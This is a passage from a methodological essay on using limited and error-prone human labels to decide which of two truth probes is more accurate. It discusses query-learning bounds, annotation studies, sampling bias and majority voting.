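Four answers recover the condition "features 1 and 2". Another example can reveal the other condition in the same way. The method requires examples that meet exactly one condition and that no single change can switch to another. Bary proved that the method can efficiently learn these rules from such examples. Without the queries, the problem is at least as hard as learning small decision trees, and most researchers believe no efficient method can learn those in general.

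Bary's experiment used a looser version of the idea. Crowdworkers had labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral and marked the words that showed the sentiment. Bary trained one classifier on the marked words and another on all reasonably common words. On positive tweets, the classifier trained on marked words reached a precision of 0.77 with a tenth of the training data, while the other reached only 0.71 with all the data. So people can supply useful information beyond a label. But nobody labeled an edited tweet, so the experiment doesn't show that people judge small edits reliably.

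A small edit can make a factual statement much harder to check. Anyone can look up whether gold is denser than lead. If an edit changes "lead" to "hassium", nobody can settle the statement by measurement, because chemists have made only a few atoms of hassium at a time. Local queries help avoid the problem with the digits, which was readability, but they don't ensure that anyone can check the statement.

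### Labelers who err or answer "don't know"

Another remedy is to design the learning method to tolerate wrong or missing answers. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, assume that a labeler may answer wrongly or say "don't care" near the boundary between positive and negative examples, and that real examples never fall in that region. They extend an algorithm of Baum's to learn a region bounded by two flat surfaces even when answers near the boundary are wrong. They also give algorithms for some simple logical rules.

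Neither assumption fits truth probes well. "A virus is alive" may be a borderline statement, because the answer depends on what "alive" means. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is hard to check, but not because it is borderline. The assumption about real examples is a bigger problem because it lets the learner ignore the region where people are unreliable, and a researcher may want a truth probe precisely for the statements people can't judge.

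Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose which questions get unreliable answers, up to a fixed number, rather than tying those answers to a boundary. They consider labelers who sometimes answer "I don't know" but are otherwise right, and labelers who sometimes give a false answer.

For the simplest rules they study, which require certain features to be present, a learner needs at most

nℓ + n + 1

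questions, where n is the number of features and ℓ is the number of "I don't know" answers. With 20 features, that is 21 questions if every answer is informative and 81 if three are "I don't know". Other problems can be much worse. If a learner needs m questions with a perfect labeler, the general bound with ℓ missing answers is

2^ℓ (m − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1

For m = 10 and ℓ = 5, this is 196 questions. The number grows so fast because the learner may have to continue separately with "yes" and "no" after every missing answer. Angluin and colleagues constructed a problem that requires almost that many, 191 in this case.

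Missing answers are easier to handle when the list of probes is short. If nobody can label one statement, the researcher can try another that divides the probes in the same way, so a missing answer usually wastes only one question. This doesn't work when people answer "I don't know" to every statement that separates two remaining probes.

The simple-rule bound counts this as success because it lets the learner classify "I don't know" cases in any way. The rationale is that a classifier's label for a blur between a 5 and a 7 doesn't matter. That is reasonable for blurs, but it would count a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks people's best check as equally good. Angluin and colleagues also have a stricter standard, which requires the learner to be right on every case. To meet it, their methods use a second kind of question, in which the learner proposes a complete classifier and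 somebody either confirms it or names an input it gets wrong. Nobody could reliably answer that question about a truth probe, because that would require knowing the truth of every statement in the domain.

### Do informative cases take people longer?

Several studies of active learning tested whether the examples a computer selects are harder for people to label. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker had pairs of annotators mark names in astronomy texts. The annotators agreed less often and took longer per token on text selected for being informative than on other text.

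*dopanim* (2024) found a smaller effect with images of similar-looking animals. On average, people spent almost a second longer on the images a classifier was most uncertain about than on randomly chosen ones, although the times varied widely.

Twelve annotators had far more trouble in *On Using Active Learning and Self-Training when Mining Performance Discussions* (2017), which concerned posts about software performance on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After a starting set of clear examples, the computer selected only borderline ones. The annotators gave matching labels in 37 of 66 shared cases. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.126. Many labels were close to random because at least one annotator was very unsure. Some of this probably came from the criteria, which the team kept revising, rather than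 from the selection of borderline posts.

A case that is hard for a classifier can still be easy for people. Brew, Greene and Cunningham collected judgments of the sentiment of economic news for *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, and found that the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement were not the same thing. All of this evidence is only a rough guide to truth probes, because uncertainty sampling selects inputs on which a classifier is unsure, while a search for firm disagreement selects inputs on which two probes are sure of opposite answers.

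Expertise also changes which cases are worth asking about. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed an expert and a non-expert who were annotating texts for language documentation. The expert did best with the examples on which the model's predictions were least certain. The non-expert did best with random examples and suggested labels. The study had only one annotator of each kind, so the result could reflect individual differences, but it makes sense that a hard example is more useful when the annotator can solve it.

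If errors are independent, seven or eight non-experts who are each wrong 40% of the time must all agree to provide as much evidence as one expert who is wrong 5% of the time. The expert is therefore cheaper even at five times the price per label.

### Twenty checkable cases out of 400

Suppose two probes score 10,000 statements and give confident but opposite answers on 400 of them. People are able to check 20 of the 400, and probe A is right on 18 of those. If the 20 were a random sample, A's accuracy on all 400 would probably be between 68% and 99%. But people were able to check these 20 for a reason, such as an encyclopedia covering the topic, and that reason may also affect which probe is right.

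The table shows two possibilities that would produce exactly the same labels.

| | A is right on the 20 checkable cases | A is right on the other 380 | A is right on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other cases are similar | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| The other cases differ in kind | 18 | 38 | 56 |

Over the whole pool of 10,000, A is 3.2 percentage points more accurate than B in the top row and 2.9 points less accurate in the bottom row. The bottom row could arise if, for example, A tracks what reference books print and B tracks what the model itself has worked out. A would then be more accurate where a reference book is available and could be less accurate elsewhere. Unless we assume something about how the 380 compare with the 20, the labels show only that A is right on between 18 and 398 of the 400.

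Sorting the cases into groups, as in mining, helps if people can check some cases in every group. This assumes that those cases resemble the others in their group, and it gives no estimate for a group in which people can't check any.

A better use of a limited budget is to draw ten of the 380 at random and give specialists a week for each. Suppose they settle six and A is right on all six. A is then right on at least six of the ten, whatever the other four answers are. If A were right on only 10% of the 380, as in the bottom row, the chance of a result this good would be less than one in 5,000. The six hard labels would therefore give the researcher evidence against the bottom row that 20 easy ones could not.

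The researcher has to draw the ten cases before anyone knows which will be easy to settle, and she has to report the four that the specialists could not settle. If the specialists choose cases that look promising, or replace the ones they cannot settle, her sample will again consist of cases that people happen to be able to check.

### When labelers share a misconception

A confident wrong label is worse than no label, because it shifts the odds toward the wrong probe instead of leaving them unchanged. Asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely if most people hold the same mistaken belief. The table shows how often the majority is wrong about a statement when each person answers independently.

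| Number of people | Each is wrong 10% of the time | Each is wrong 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 92% |

Majority voting pushes the error rate towards zero when it starts below one half, and towards 100% when it starts above.

The same thing happens across statements. Suppose probe A tracks truth, probe B tracks common belief, and labelers are wrong on 70% of the cases where the probes disagree. Out of ten labels on such cases, about seven will match B and three will match A. A researcher who assumes an error rate of 10% will calculate odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of B. If she collects ten more labels and they split the same way, the odds in favor of the wrong probe rise to about 43 million to 1.

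The labelers may still be very accurate on ordinary statements, because the search picks out their mistakes just as it picks out a generator's. Testing them on statements like "Paris is in France" would therefore miss the problem. The researcher needs control questions of the same kind as the disagreement cases, with answers she already knows. If a labeler gets 14 of 20 of these wrong, the researcher should not use that person's unaided judgments to choose between the probes.

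Angluin and colleagues distinguish errors that vary when somebody repeats a question from persistent errors, which stay the same. Repeating the question helps only with the first kind. A misconception is persistent, so the learner has to ask related questions and use the answers to correct the error. For truth probes, a good related question doesn't depend on the mistaken belief. For example, many people who hear that Rome is farther north than New York will say "false" at once. If the researcher asks them to look up the two latitudes, they will find about 41.9 degrees for Rome and 40.7 for New York, which gives the right label. Requiring a source for every verdict has a similar effect, provided the source doesn't repeat the misconception.

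### Measuring how often people can check

These problems matter more if disagreement cases are much harder to check than other statements. An experiment could measure this directly:

1. Collect statements whose answers the experimenter knows but the participants do not. These could include unpublished measurements, or numbers made by multiplying two large primes, which only their maker knows how to factor.
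2. Score the statements with both probes. Pair each firm disagreement with a statement on which the probes firmly agree, matching the pair for topic, sentence form, length and truth value.
3. Assign the statements at random to people with different levels of expertise and different amounts of time, without showing them the scores or telling them which statements divide the probes.
4. Record whether each person reaches a verified answer, meaning a correct verdict with evidence that somebody else can confirm. Count "don't know" and confident wrong answers separately.

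The experimenter should not match the pairs for difficulty, because a difference in difficulty is what the experiment is meant to detect. These invented results show how the figures might look:

| Who checks | Time allowed | Verified answers, probes agree | Verified answers, probes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist with web access | 2 minutes | 85% | 50% |
| Non-specialist with web access | 1 hour | 95% | 80% |
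| Specialist | 1 hour | 98% | 95% |

Here the gap shrinks from 35 points to three, so disagreement cases take more effort but can still be checked. If specialists verified only 50% of the disagreement cases even after a week, the researcher would have good reason to suspect that the rival probe differs from truth mainly where checking fails. With 200 statements of each type per row, and each statement going to one person, a difference between 80% and 60% would be about 4.5 times its standard error, so the experiment doesn't need to be very large.

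Hachey and colleagues came close to this design by comparing agreement and annotation time on selected text and other text, but their task was marking names. Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness here, because labelers who share a misconception will agree. The results should therefore report confident wrong answers separately. A labeler who answers "don't know" to half of the disagreement cases and is right about the rest can still help choose between the probes, but one who confidently gets most of them wrong will favor the wrong probe.

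The experiment can't include statements whose answers nobody knows. It could still show whether the gap closes as people get more time and expertise, which would be some evidence about what would happen with even more of both. The result would apply only to the pair of probes tested, because probes for common belief and expert opinion differ from the truth on different statements.
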